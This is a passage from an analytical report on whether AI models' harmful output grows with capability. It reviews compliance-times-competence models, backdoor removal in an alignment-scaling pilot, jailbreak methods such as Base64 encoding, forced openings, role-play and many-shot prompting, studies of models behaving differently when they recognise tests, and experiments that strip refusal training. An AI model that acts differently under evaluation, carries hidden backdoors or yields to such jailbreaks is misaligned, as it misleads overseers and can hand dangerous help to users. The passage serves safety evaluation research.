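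Most usefulness scores fall in between, because they give partial credit to answers that sound helpful but wouldn't work. Suppose the weaker model's attempts get an average rating of 0.6 and the stronger model's get 0.8, while their true competence is 0.40 and 0.80. Compliance then has to fall by only a quarter to keep the benchmark score constant, but competence doubles, so H grows by half. Training to a target score offsets growth in competence only to the extent that the growth raises the score.

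How closely real developers follow the three premises is an empirical question. The offset is exact only if a developer holds usable harmful output at a fixed target. A developer might instead set no numerical target, tighten the target with each generation, or accept a worse score under commercial pressure.

### Which models the public sees

Release decisions can create an offset even if the developer never adjusts its training. For example, a developer might have nine candidate models, one for each combination of three competence levels (0.20, 0.40 and 0.80) and three compliance rates (0.0125, 0.025 and 0.05). Competence and compliance are unrelated among the nine. The developer releases only the six models with an H of at most 0.01.

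| Competence (p) | Average c, all candidates | Average H, all candidates | Average c, released models | Average H, released models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.9% | 0.58% | 2.9% | 0.58% |
| 0.40 | 2.9% | 1.17% | 1.9% | 0.75% |
| 0.80 | 2.9% | 2.33% | 1.25% | 1.00% |

Harmful output quadruples as competence increases among all the candidates, but rises by only about 70 percent among the released ones. The more competent released models also comply less, even though capability has no effect on refusal in this example. This is because incompetent models pass no matter how often they comply, while the most competent ones pass only if they happen to refuse nearly everything.

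Weinberger analyses Andersen's kind of example in the same way. Both balancing mechanisms affect whether an animal survives, so biologists who study only living animals find the mechanisms correlated. This selection bias disappears if the data include the animals that died. For language models, the equivalent would be a record of the candidates a developer held back, which outsiders rarely have.

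Selecting models that pass a test also favors those that pass by luck. A model with a true rate of 0.02, twice the target, will give 4 or fewer usable answers in about one out of ten tests of 400 requests. If a developer tests many versions of a model and releases one that passes, its score will tend to understate how much harm it does, even on similar prompts. Retesting it on new requests from the same population would reveal this.

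As the table also shows, selecting models with a one-sided cut weakens the relation between capability and harmful output but does not remove it. The line becomes flat only if the developer also trains models towards the limit, or if most candidates are already close to it.

### The effort needed to hold a target

The second premise assumes that developers can keep meeting the same target as their models grow. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a preprint, proposes a way to measure how hard this is. He defines the alignment burden as the effort that a given training method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. For each type of risk, he models it as

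B = aN<sup>α</sup>

where N is the size or capability of the model and a and α are constants to estimate from data. If the budget for safety training grows in proportion to N, an α below 1 means that the burden takes up a shrinking share of the budget. Canale calls this "scaling helps". Above 1, the burden outgrows the budget, and the developer must eventually stop scaling, relax the target or find a cheaper method.

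He also distinguishes observed alignment, measured by the developer's own evaluation, from audited alignment, measured by a further check. Suppose a developer has found and corrected 90 failures, and 30 others exist that its evaluation can't detect. Observed alignment is 100 percent. If an audit finds half of the hidden failures, audited alignment is 90 out of 105, or about 86 percent. The true figure is 90 out of 120, or 75 percent. In Canale's model, observed alignment stays at 100 percent by construction, however many hidden failures accumulate, and a benchmark score held at its target is uninformative for a similar reason.

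To estimate α for real models, he ran a pilot on Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models, using sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). He trained a small add-on to each model with the same recipe, checked the failure rate at intervals, and recorded how many training examples it took to reach the target. Three of the tests offered the model two possible answers and covered false answers, stated preferences for things like power and self-preservation, and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever view the user has expressed). For a fourth test, he used versions of the models that the developer had already trained to follow instructions, in five sizes from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. He planted a backdoor in these models, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off.

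| Risk | Target | α (training compute) | 95% interval, adjusted for five analyses | Canale's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | at most 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | scaling helps |
| Risky stated preferences | at most 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | at most 55% agreement | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | at most 10% | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | undetermined |
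| Backdoor, trigger unknown | at most 10% | no estimate | none | undetermined |

Doubling the size of a model raises the compute needed to correct it by about 40 percent if α is 0.48, and by about 85 percent if α is 0.89. When the trainer didn't know the backdoor's trigger, 4,096 examples of safety training failed to remove the behaviour at four of the five model sizes.

The sycophancy results come closest to showing the effect of a maintained target. Before the corrective training, agreement with the user rose with model size, from 61 percent to 96 percent. Canale trained each model until agreement fell to 55 percent or less, and in the registered runs it never dropped below 47 percent. The models that had reached the target would therefore show little or no relation between size and sycophancy. The stopping rule produces this flatness, so the result illustrates the mechanism but is not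 a discovery about the models.

In the other two tests, larger models needed fewer examples to reach the target. For risky preferences, the number of examples fell roughly as the square root of model size. A developer who gave every model the same number of examples would therefore probably overshoot the target on the largest ones. A fixed recipe won't generally produce cancellation, so the developer has to adjust the training based on the test results.

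Canale reports several weaknesses in these estimates. The burden grows faster among the larger models than the overall exponents suggest, and at the top of the range it may be growing as fast as model size. The result for false answers depends heavily on the large models' low starting rates, since the untrained 72-billion-parameter model gave only 12 percent false answers. When the target was instead for each model to halve its own starting rate, the exponent was 0.57, compared with 0.09 for the original target measured in a comparable way, and the verdict became undetermined. A repeat on the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, gave the same two verdicts of "scaling helps", but the one for risky preferences depended on the smallest model. The burden also leaves out the work of finding failures and checking the corrections, and evaluation alone took between 45 and 71 percent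 of the computing time for models of 3 billion parameters and up.

The larger gap is that the pilot didn't test any harmful requests. Canale explored a jailbreak category, with prompts designed to get around refusal, but dropped it before registering the study. He also measured no equivalent of competence given compliance, so his data cannot show a fall in c offsetting a rise in p. The burden exponent, α, doesn't measure compliance either, because two models can need very different amounts of training to reach the same compliance rate. Cancellation is possible at any value of α that the developer can afford. The pilot supports the premise that developers can hold some failure rates at a fixed target across a wide range of model sizes, with a burden that grows more slowly than the models do. It didn't test whether this is also true of usable answers to harmful requests.

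## When a null result holds only for some prompts

A developer that trains models to meet a target for harmful output controls that output only on the prompts it tests. People also send prompts in other languages, at other lengths and with tools attached. A finding that harmful output doesn't change with capability on the benchmark applies to these other prompts only if compliance and competence change with capability in the same way on both.

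### Local and global nulls

To compare prompt distributions, c, p and H each need a subscript. For a model of capability k and harmful requests from distribution D,

H<sub>D</sub>(k) = c<sub>D</sub>(k) × p<sub>D</sub>(k)

A local null means that H<sub>D</sub>(k) has no detectable relation to k across the models under study on one prompt distribution, D. A global null is the same result on every relevant distribution, so anyone who claims one has to say which distributions are relevant. A company that offers only a short English chat window has far fewer distributions to cover than one whose model browses the web and runs code.

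Suppose there is an exact local null on the benchmark prompts, B, so the proportional changes in compliance (c) and competence (p) cancel between a less capable model (k₁) and a more capable one (k₂). The null carries over to another distribution of prompts, D, if the ratios c<sub>D</sub>(k₂) / c<sub>D</sub>(k₁) and p<sub>D</sub>(k₂) / p<sub>D</sub>(k₁) have the same values as on B, even if the levels differ. For example, suppose compliance on B falls from 0.10 to 0.05 while competence rises from 0.40 to 0.80, which gives both models a harmful output rate of 0.04. If compliance on D falls from 0.60 to 0.30 and each model's competence is the same as on B, the two models still have equal harmful output rates, at 0.24, even though refusal is much weaker on D.

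H can still change on D if only one of the two ratios matches its benchmark value. Suppose compliance halves on D as it does on B, but the requests are so hard that competence rises from 0.01 to 0.08. H then quadruples, from 0.001 to 0.004. Both ratios could also differ from their benchmark values and still cancel, but the benchmark result gives no reason to expect that.

The table shows the same three pairs of models on prompts where refusal training has little effect, so every model attempts half the requests. Their competence is the same as before.

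| Case | Model | H on the benchmark | c on the new prompts | p | H on the new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling | Less capable | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Cancelling | More capable | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Blocked | Less capable | 0.0004 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Blocked | More capable | 0.0008 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Absent | Less capable | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Absent | More capable | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

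In the cancelling and blocked pairs, the more capable model gives about 160 usable answers to 400 new requests and the less capable one gives about 80, a difference that is easy to detect. In the absent pair, both models give about 80. The new prompts therefore distinguish the absent case from the other two, but a researcher still needs the benchmark compliance rates to tell cancelling from blocked.

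The example assumes that competence stays the same when refusal weakens. If the more capable model in the cancelling pair mainly attempts easy requests on the benchmark, its competence on the new prompts will be below 0.80 and H will rise less than in the example. The absent case stays flat if the new prompts again ask for insults and private facts, but probably not if they ask for chemical syntheses.

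### Mixing distributions

In actual use, harmful requests come from a mixture of prompt distributions. If a share w<sub>D</sub> of them comes from each distribution D, the overall rate of harmful output is the average of the rates for each distribution, weighted by w<sub>D</sub>. The change in the overall rate with capability is the same weighted average of the changes for each distribution.

Suppose that 90 percent of harmful requests resemble the benchmark, where H is 0.04 for both models of the cancelling pair. The other 10 percent resemble the new prompts, where H rises from 0.20 to 0.40. The overall change is

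0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02

Overall harmful output rises from 0.056 to 0.076, an increase of about a third, but a benchmark drawn from the larger group would not detect any of this increase. A test of 400 requests drawn from the whole mixture would detect it only about one time in five. Scoring the 40 unusual requests separately would detect it about half the time, because the other 360, for which harmful output stays flat, would no longer dilute the difference.

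The shares can change too. People may retry a refused request in another form, so those who want harmful answers will tend to move towards prompts that get them. If the new prompts made up half of harmful requests, the overall rise would be 0.10, even though neither model had changed.

### Why refusal may cover fewer prompts than capability

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) introduced the idea that refusal extends to fewer kinds of prompts than capability does. In *Jailbroken*, they proposed two reasons why jailbreaks succeed against safety-trained models.

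They call the first reason competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a user can tell the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. The model has learned to follow harmless-looking instructions, and in ordinary text a refusal would be very unlikely after such an opening. On 32 harmful requests, this instruction raised GPT-4's rate of on-topic answers from 3 percent to 22 percent. When the required opening was a plain greeting, the rate was only 6 percent.

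The other reason is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers much more text, and more varied text, than safety training does, so a model learns to handle kinds of input that its refusal examples never included. Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models learned it in pretraining, but their safety training probably contained few or no harmful requests in that form. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play jailbreak in the study, and even a harmless question in the same format, which suggests that Anthropic had trained it against role-play. It still answered 38 percent of the requests in Base64.

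The study also contains a real null result that holds only for some prompts. The table shows the share of the 32 requests that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the more capable GPT-4 each answered on topic.

| Form of the request | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3% | 3% |
| Base64 | 3% | 34% |
| A popular role-play jailbreak | 97% | 75% |
| Any of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer plain requests equally often, but GPT-4 answers more of the encoded requests and fewer of the role-play ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies to 91 percent of the Base64 requests were unclear because it could not decode them. A model has to decode a request before it can attempt it, so greater capability can make a model more likely to comply with encoded requests, as well as better at carrying them out.

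The equal rates in the first row are weak evidence of cancellation, because three percent is only one request out of 32 and may be a floor effect. Wei and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that GPT-4 responds to disallowed requests 82 percent less often than GPT-3.5, but 32 requests are too few to detect that difference if the weaker model answers only one of them. They also scored whether an answer was on topic, not whether it was accurate, so these percentages are closer to c than to H. This matters most in the last row. If both models comply with everything, H equals p, and the more competent model gives more usable harmful answers even though their compliance scores are identical.

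Wei and colleagues argue that larger models will not solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what developers train a model to do, whatever its size, and safety training has to cover every new skill that a larger model picks up. They therefore call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. For instance, a filter must be able to decode Base64 to flag a harmful request written in it.

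Researchers still use the two categories. *SafeWork-R1* (2025), a report on a model trained for both safety and reasoning, sorts its jailbreak tests by them. But later work points to causes beyond a shortage of varied examples. *Jailbreak Context Lingers* (2026) summarizes studies of models' internals. One found that detecting harm and producing a refusal use separable internal directions, so a model might detect that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. Another found that the effect of safety training can be concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply, which would help explain why a forced opening works. Nguyen and colleagues found that the training method also changes how a model computes refusal. Training on chains of reasoning produced a distinct kind of computation in all three models they studied. Adding refusal examples from a new distribution may therefore help more under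 one training method than another.

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that part of the gap is inherent. They analyse a control problem in which a controller must do well at a task, with or without a safety requirement that it withstand disturbances. They prove that in many cases the rule linking each task to its best controller has a higher Lipschitz constant (the most the output can change per unit of change in the input) when the safety requirement applies. When the constant is high, similar tasks can require quite different safe behaviour, so it is harder to infer from the training tasks what to do on a new one.

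Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained agents, including one built on a language model, to imitate either a safe teacher, which avoided or handled hazards while carrying out a task, or one that ignored safety. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks. Refusing a harmful request is a different skill from avoiding or handling hazards, so the result supports the same conclusion about refusal only by analogy.

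### Changing the safety data

If refusal depends on which examples a developer used, changing the examples should change which prompts the model refuses. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that can test this.

Their main panel has 150 models, each with 1 billion parameters. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, and those three differed only in the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its data. They then gave each of the 75 base models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and an automated judge recorded how often it failed to refuse each one.

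A difference between one small and one large model on a narrow set of prompts, such as a single jailbreak template, may have nothing to do with capability, because compliance on such prompts depends partly on chance differences between pretraining runs. Two copies of the same base model tended to comply with the same prompts, and their non-refusal rates across the prompts had an average correlation of 0.984 after a correction for sampling noise. The correlation was 0.811 for models from different pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.779 for models with different pretraining data. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on a model from another run on the same data in only 27 percent of pairs.

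To test a change in safety data, Chang and colleagues returned to three base models that shared one pretraining dataset. They replaced all 110,800 safety examples in the supervised fine-tuning data with the same number from other public sources. They kept the number of refusals of harmful prompts and the rest of the training the same. They had predicted that two models from the same pretraining run would still have a correlation above 0.811 when their safety data differed, but the correlation was 0.558.

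The prompts came from two sources, and most of the shift was on one of them.

| Source of the prompts | Same pretraining run, different safety data | Different pretraining runs, original safety data |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak (2,000 prompts) | 0.390 | 0.854 |
| HarmBench human jailbreaks (1,212 prompts) | 0.821 | 0.773 |

WildJailbreak is a public collection of jailbreak prompts with separate training and test sets, and HarmBench is a public benchmark of harmful requests. Chang and colleagues removed nearly 50,000 WildJailbreak training examples that were in the original safety data. On WildJailbreak's test prompts, changing the safety data affected which prompts got past a model far more than changing its pretraining run did. On HarmBench prompts, changing the safety data had slightly less effect than changing the pretraining run. We would expect this if refusal training acts most strongly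 on prompts like its own examples. But the researchers split the prompts by source after seeing the data, and they tried only one replacement safety set. Their comparisons also rely on correlations, which reflect which prompts get through rather than how many.

### Models that recognise tests

A benchmark can also differ from ordinary use because its prompts look like a test. If models refuse more when they recognise a test, and more capable models recognise tests better, compliance will fall with capability on the benchmark but not elsewhere. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, cite a 2025 study by Chaudhary and colleagues as evidence that recognition grows with model size. In the six open models they examined, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activations to separate test prompts from real conversations better than chance,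 yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's replies to test prompts gave no sign that it had recognised a test. The link to refusal is less clear. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds more refusal in responses that mention a test, but describes this as a correlation and notes that such mentions are unevenly spread across prompts. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, suppressed a set of neurons associated with such mentions. In one model, QwQ-32B, this also reduced refusals, but the mentions explained only 4 to 10 percent of the drop, and about half of it came from the neurons' direct effect on refusal. The framing of a request can still affect compliance. In experiments on open models, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found significant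 framing effects in 21 of 140 comparisons on HarmBench, with compliance rising by as much as 30 percentage points. For test recognition to hide the effect of capability on harmful output, its own effect on refusal would also have to grow with capability, and a link between recognition and refusal within one model does not establish that.

### When refusal carries over

Refusal sometimes generalizes well, so a null result on a benchmark need not hide a rise in harmful output on other prompts. Chang and colleagues expected their models to refuse less often after the safety data changed, but the average non-refusal rate on the jailbreak prompts fell from 0.49 to 0.25. It also fell for models pretrained on two other datasets. The automated judge makes many mistakes on these prompts, and a later stage of training still contained some of the removed prompts, but neither obviously explains a fall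 this large. Results on whether refusal generalizes across languages are mixed. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that safety training only in languages with plentiful data left an attack success rate of 1.16 percent for one model on one multilingual test, but 23.39 percent for another model on a different test. *AfriGuard* (2026) found low refusal of unsafe prompts in most African languages.

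Strong refusal on new prompts is not enough for a null result to carry over to them. If both models of the cancelling pair comply equally rarely on those prompts, H doubles with competence, as it does in the blocked pair. The more capable model's extra refusal must also generalize to the new prompts.

The extra refusal may also be larger on the new prompts than on the benchmark. If compliance there falls from 0.10 to 0.02 while competence doubles, H falls from 0.04 to 0.016. The slope on those prompts would then be negative, and the more capable model would be less dangerous there, even though the benchmark is flat. GPT-4's lower compliance with role-play jailbreaks is some evidence for this.

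Chang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they gave models of three sizes the same pretraining data and the same safety training. The average non-refusal rate fell from 0.784 at 150 million parameters to 0.703 at 300 million and 0.491 at 1 billion. Release date cannot explain this fall, so it supports the mediated structure, in which greater capability itself leads to more refusal. However, the result comes from very small models and a single pretraining dataset, and it concerns only compliance. Compliance fell by a factor of 1.6 from the smallest size to the largest, so harmful output fell only if competence grew by less than 60 percent. Models this small start with so little competence that it could easily grow by more than that, and the larger models would then produce more usable harmful answers despite refusing more.

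## Suppressed ability and missing ability

A model that gives no usable harmful answers may have suppressed ability, meaning it refuses but would succeed if it tried, or missing ability, meaning it would fail even if it tried. A benchmark that counts only usable answers scores both models zero, but only the model with suppressed ability becomes dangerous when someone gets past its refusals.

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss provides examples of both suppressed and missing ability. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested its knowledge of biology in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The ordinary version scored 0.0 on a test with long written answers because it refused. A version trained to stop refusing, and given extra training in biology, scored above the human experts. That version still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols,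 despite training aimed at that skill. The ordinary model had rarely refused those questions, so refusal can't explain the shortfall.

Comparing a model with and without its refusals shows whether it produces little harmful output because refusal suppresses an ability or because the ability is missing. The rate of harmful output is H = c × p, where c is the share of requests the model attempts and p is its success rate on those attempts. Removing refusal pushes c towards 1, so H rises towards the model's success rate when it attempts every request. If H rises sharply, refusal was suppressing an ability the model already had. If H stays low even though the model now attempts everything, the ability was missing.

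This works only if the modification doesn't change the model's competence. Wallace and colleagues attribute their modified model's gains partly to lost refusal and partly to added skill, so the rise from 0.0 doesn't measure suppression alone. A modification can also damage a model, which makes suppressed ability look missing.

### Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 with and without refusals

Dombrowski and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They measured each model's accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark and its compliance with harmful questions, both as released and with its safeguards removed. They multiplied accuracy by compliance for each version and called the difference between the two results the "safety gap".

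The Llama models' accuracy in biology rose from about 55 percent at the smallest size to about 85 percent at the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The released models usually complied with fewer than 5 percent of 283 questions about biological weapons. With the safeguards removed, compliance rose to 95 percent according to the paper's summary, or as high as 100 percent according to its detailed results.

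The table gives the biology figures for the only type of modification that the researchers applied to every size. The products come from the researchers' rounded rates.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance, as released | Product, as released | Compliance, safeguards removed | Product, safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.57 | 2% | 0.01 | 58% | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.66 | 3% | 0.02 | 70% | 0.47 |
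| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0% | 0.00 | 73% | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.83 | 39% | 0.32 | 81% | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.82 | 18% | 0.15 | 78% | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.85 | 3% | 0.03 | 80% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.51 | 74% | 0.38 | 51% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.67 | 75% | 0.50 | 79% | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 43% | 0.32 | 98% | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.81 | 20% | 0.16 | 95% | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.84 | 21% | 0.18 | 92% | 0.77 |

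The Llama models' refusals suppressed answers the models could already give. Once the safeguards were removed, the same models answered most of the questions, and their knowledge was unchanged. The two smallest Qwen models rarely refused to begin with, and the modified 0.5B version complied less often than the original.

The gap also widens with size, from 0.32 for the smallest Llama model to 0.65 for the largest. Better knowledge explains only part of the increase. Among the modified Llama models, accuracy rises about 1.5-fold from the smallest to the largest, but compliance also rises about 1.4-fold. The small models may score lower on compliance because the modification worked less completely on them, or because the StrongREJECT scorer, which marks down vague replies, counted some of their poor attempts as refusals.

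### Did refusal improve with scale?

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the product of accuracy and compliance as roughly constant with size for the released models, and conclude that refusal improves with scale just as capabilities do. The fall in compliance would then cancel the gain in accuracy. If accuracy rises from 0.55 to 0.85, for example, compliance must fall by about 35 percent, to 0.55/0.85 of its starting value, to keep the product constant.

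The Llama models show no such drop. Compliance rose from 2 percent in the smallest model to 3 percent in the largest on the biology questions, from 3 to 6 percent on chemical weapons and from 3 to 5 percent on cyberattacks. Across all 1,111 questions, it rose from about 2.7 percent to about 4.8 percent. The biology product more than doubled, from 0.011 to 0.026, but the increase is almost invisible on a chart that also includes values of 0.7.

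A floor effect explains the flat stretches better than cancellation does. The test was also too small to detect the drop that cancellation requires. A 35 percent fall from a rate of 2 percent would reduce the count from about 6 answers out of 283 to about 4, and detecting that reliably would take more than 5,000 questions per model.

The 70B models don't fit a constant product. Llama-3.3-70B complied with 18 percent of the biology questions, which makes its product about 13 times that of the smallest model. Dombrowski and colleagues note this exception and say earlier work found it too. They also tested Llama-3.1-70B, which complied with 39 percent, but left it off their charts because its results overlap with those of Llama-3.3-70B. The modified versions' results do overlap, but the released versions' compliance rates differ by 21 percentage points.

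Two models with the same number of parameters and nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in how often they refuse, most likely because their post-training differed. These differences could also distort the comparison across sizes, because the Llama series mixes three releases (3.1, 3.2 and 3.3).

Refusal became more common with size among the Qwen models. Compliance fell from 74 to 21 percent, a relative drop of 72 percent. A relative drop of 39 percent would have been enough to offset the rise in accuracy. The product of compliance and accuracy first rose from 0.38 to 0.50, then fell to 0.18. On this measure, the larger Qwen models were less dangerous as released.

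For one pair of Qwen models, the drop in compliance nearly cancels the gain in accuracy. On the cyber questions, compliance fell from 73 percent at 0.5B to 58 percent at 1.5B, while accuracy rose from 0.34 to 0.41, so the product of the two barely changed, from 0.25 to 0.24. But this is one pair picked from many, and the match depends on how one measures competence. A rough correction for guessing among four answers turns an accuracy of a into (a − 0.25)/0.75, and with it the product rises by about 40 percent from the smaller model to the larger.

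Across the whole Qwen series, corrected biology accuracy grows 2.3-fold from the smallest model to the largest, compared with 1.6-fold before the correction. Compliance falls by a factor of 3.5, so the product of accuracy and compliance falls by about a third instead of by half. If the 72B model is more than 3.5 times as likely as the 0.5B model to write a usable answer when it complies, harmful output rose with size despite the extra refusals. That seems quite possible, since writing instructions is much harder than choosing a multiple-choice answer. The fall in compliance is large enough to hide substantial growth in competence, but multiple-choice scores can't establish how much competence grew.

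### Two tests multiplied together

Estimating competence from a separate exam is less of a problem for a modified model that attempts nearly everything than for a released Llama model that answers only 6 of 283 questions, which may be the mildest ones. The estimate is therefore weakest for the released models, and the case for cancellation depends on those models.

Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product will be too high if models do worse on dangerous questions than on benign ones. They also had the models answer harmless trivia questions. Some modifications lowered the quality of these answers by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, but hardly changed multiple-choice accuracy. This damage may make the small modified models less useful to an attacker than their products suggest.

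The floor in the Llama results also depends on the questions and the scorer. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Messenger (2026) gave some of the same models 20 harmful requests about subjects such as fraud, harassment and malware. The released 1B, 3B and 8B Llama models complied with 57, 30 and 57 percent of these requests, compared with 0 to 3 percent of the biological weapons questions. Qwen2.5-7B complied at similar rates on both sets, 38 percent here and 43 percent on biology. These rates are rough because there were only 20 requests. The scorer also checked only for refusal phrases near the start of each reply, so it could count a useless answer as compliance. Messenger didn't measure dangerous ability, so these results concern only c.

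As of October 2026, no one seems to have directly replicated the trend with size. Dombrowski and colleagues say they would need more than two model families to generalize, and that both families have fairly limited safeguards. Models trained to resist tampering might have a smaller gap, though Dombrowski and colleagues cite later work that found such training brittle.

### Trying to make the ability missing

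Developers can also try to keep a model from acquiring a dangerous ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), removing harmful material from pretraining data shows promise. It may work better against complex harms, such as help with developing weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text.

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. To test whether this reduced the model's ability in biology, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. They trained both to stop refusing, so that refusal couldn't hide a difference. The two performed similarly on biology, which suggests the reduction had little effect.

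A model that no longer refuses may score low and still have the ability. Unlearning can lower a model's score on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions that a lower score doesn't demonstrate complete or robust removal. A stricter test is whether further training can produce the ability. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even versions trained for misuse did not reach the company's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

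This is better evidence of missing ability than a refusal, but it covers only the training methods OpenAI tried. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the effectiveness of such safeguards against real attackers as uncertain, partly because their robustness is hard to evaluate.

### Closed models before and after safeguards

Outsiders can rarely make the comparison for closed models because they can't modify the weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI tried to test Claude Opus 4.7 on a cyber benchmark. The model refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the test or measure the model's ability.

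Even testers with more access may leave some refusals in place. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares an open-weight Chinese model with closed American ones. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the closed models without system-level safeguards, such as separate filters, but these versions still had their refusal training. The scores could therefore understate a model's ability on any task it refused.

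Developers can test versions of their models that never had refusal training, but their reporting has been uneven. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from FAR.AI, the organisation behind the Safety Gap Toolkit, compares developers' practices around the time of OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. OpenAI had published results for o1 from before and after safeguards were added, but had not yet done so for o3. Anthropic had published results for versions of Claude that refused less, but no matching results for the finished models. Google had reported only on the finished Gemini 1.5.

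Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covers up to three configurations of one model: the model alone, the model with system-level safeguards, and a "helpful-only" variant without refusal training. Before safeguards, Meta couldn't rule out that the model's capabilities were "high risk" in chemistry and biology or in cybersecurity. After safeguards, it rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower". These ratings separate what the model can do from what Meta expects users to get out of it.

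Meta's figures also include a case in which refusal changed far more than capability. From Muse Spark 1.0 to 1.1, the score on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, rose from 65.4 to 92.9 percent, while the success rate of attacks on a version of StrongREJECT fell from 25.2 to 0.5 percent. No plausible growth in capability would offset a fiftyfold fall in successful attacks, so harmful output on those prompts almost certainly decreased even though the model became more capable.

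A model may refuse a task that it also lacks the ability to do. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an influence campaign on its own. The fully trained model refused, and the helpful-only version was well below the level needed for an autonomous operation, so removing the refusals would not have made the model able to run one.

Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of its cyber tests when both ran without safeguards, but the two performed comparably with safeguards. This is evidence that safeguards can hide a gain in capability. It doesn't show that refusal training alone did so, because the safeguards may also include separate filters.

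## Many-shot prompts and long contexts

A user can weaken a model's refusals without modifying its weights, by adding other text to the prompt. If a prompt lists several English words, each followed by its French translation, and ends with one more English word, a language model will usually translate that word too, even though the prompt never asks for a translation. This is called in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same.

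In-context learning makes a model more useful, since a user can show it a new task instead of training it. But if the examples show an assistant complying with harmful requests, the same capability can lead the model to comply with the next one. Researchers call each example a shot, and they call this way of getting past refusals many-shot jailbreaking. It adds a causal path from capability to harmful output:

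```
capability --(+)--> in-context learning --(+)--> compliance --(+)--> harmful output
```

An ordinary benchmark prompt contains no examples, so this path has no effect there. In a prompt with many examples, it could make a more capable model comply more. Capability would then raise both compliance and competence, and nothing would offset the gain in competence.

### The power law

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) measured how the effect grows with the number of examples. It tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are now several generations old. On several kinds of harmful request, the method never worked on Claude 2.0 with 5 examples but worked consistently with 256.

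To get around the floor effect, Anil and colleagues also recorded the probability that a model assigns to a particular harmful response. That probability can rise a great deal before such a response ever turns up in a sample. They found that it follows a power law:

−E[log P] = Cn<sup>−α</sup> + K

Here P is the probability of the harmful response, E is an average over requests, and n is the number of examples. Since P is less than 1, the left side is positive, and it falls as the harmful response becomes more likely. The exponent α sets how fast the left side falls as n grows, K is the value it approaches, and C is its height above K when n is 1. (C and K are fitted constants, unrelated to the compliance rate c and capability k.) If K is zero, the relation is a straight line on logarithmic axes, where C sets the line's height, or intercept, and α sets its steepness.

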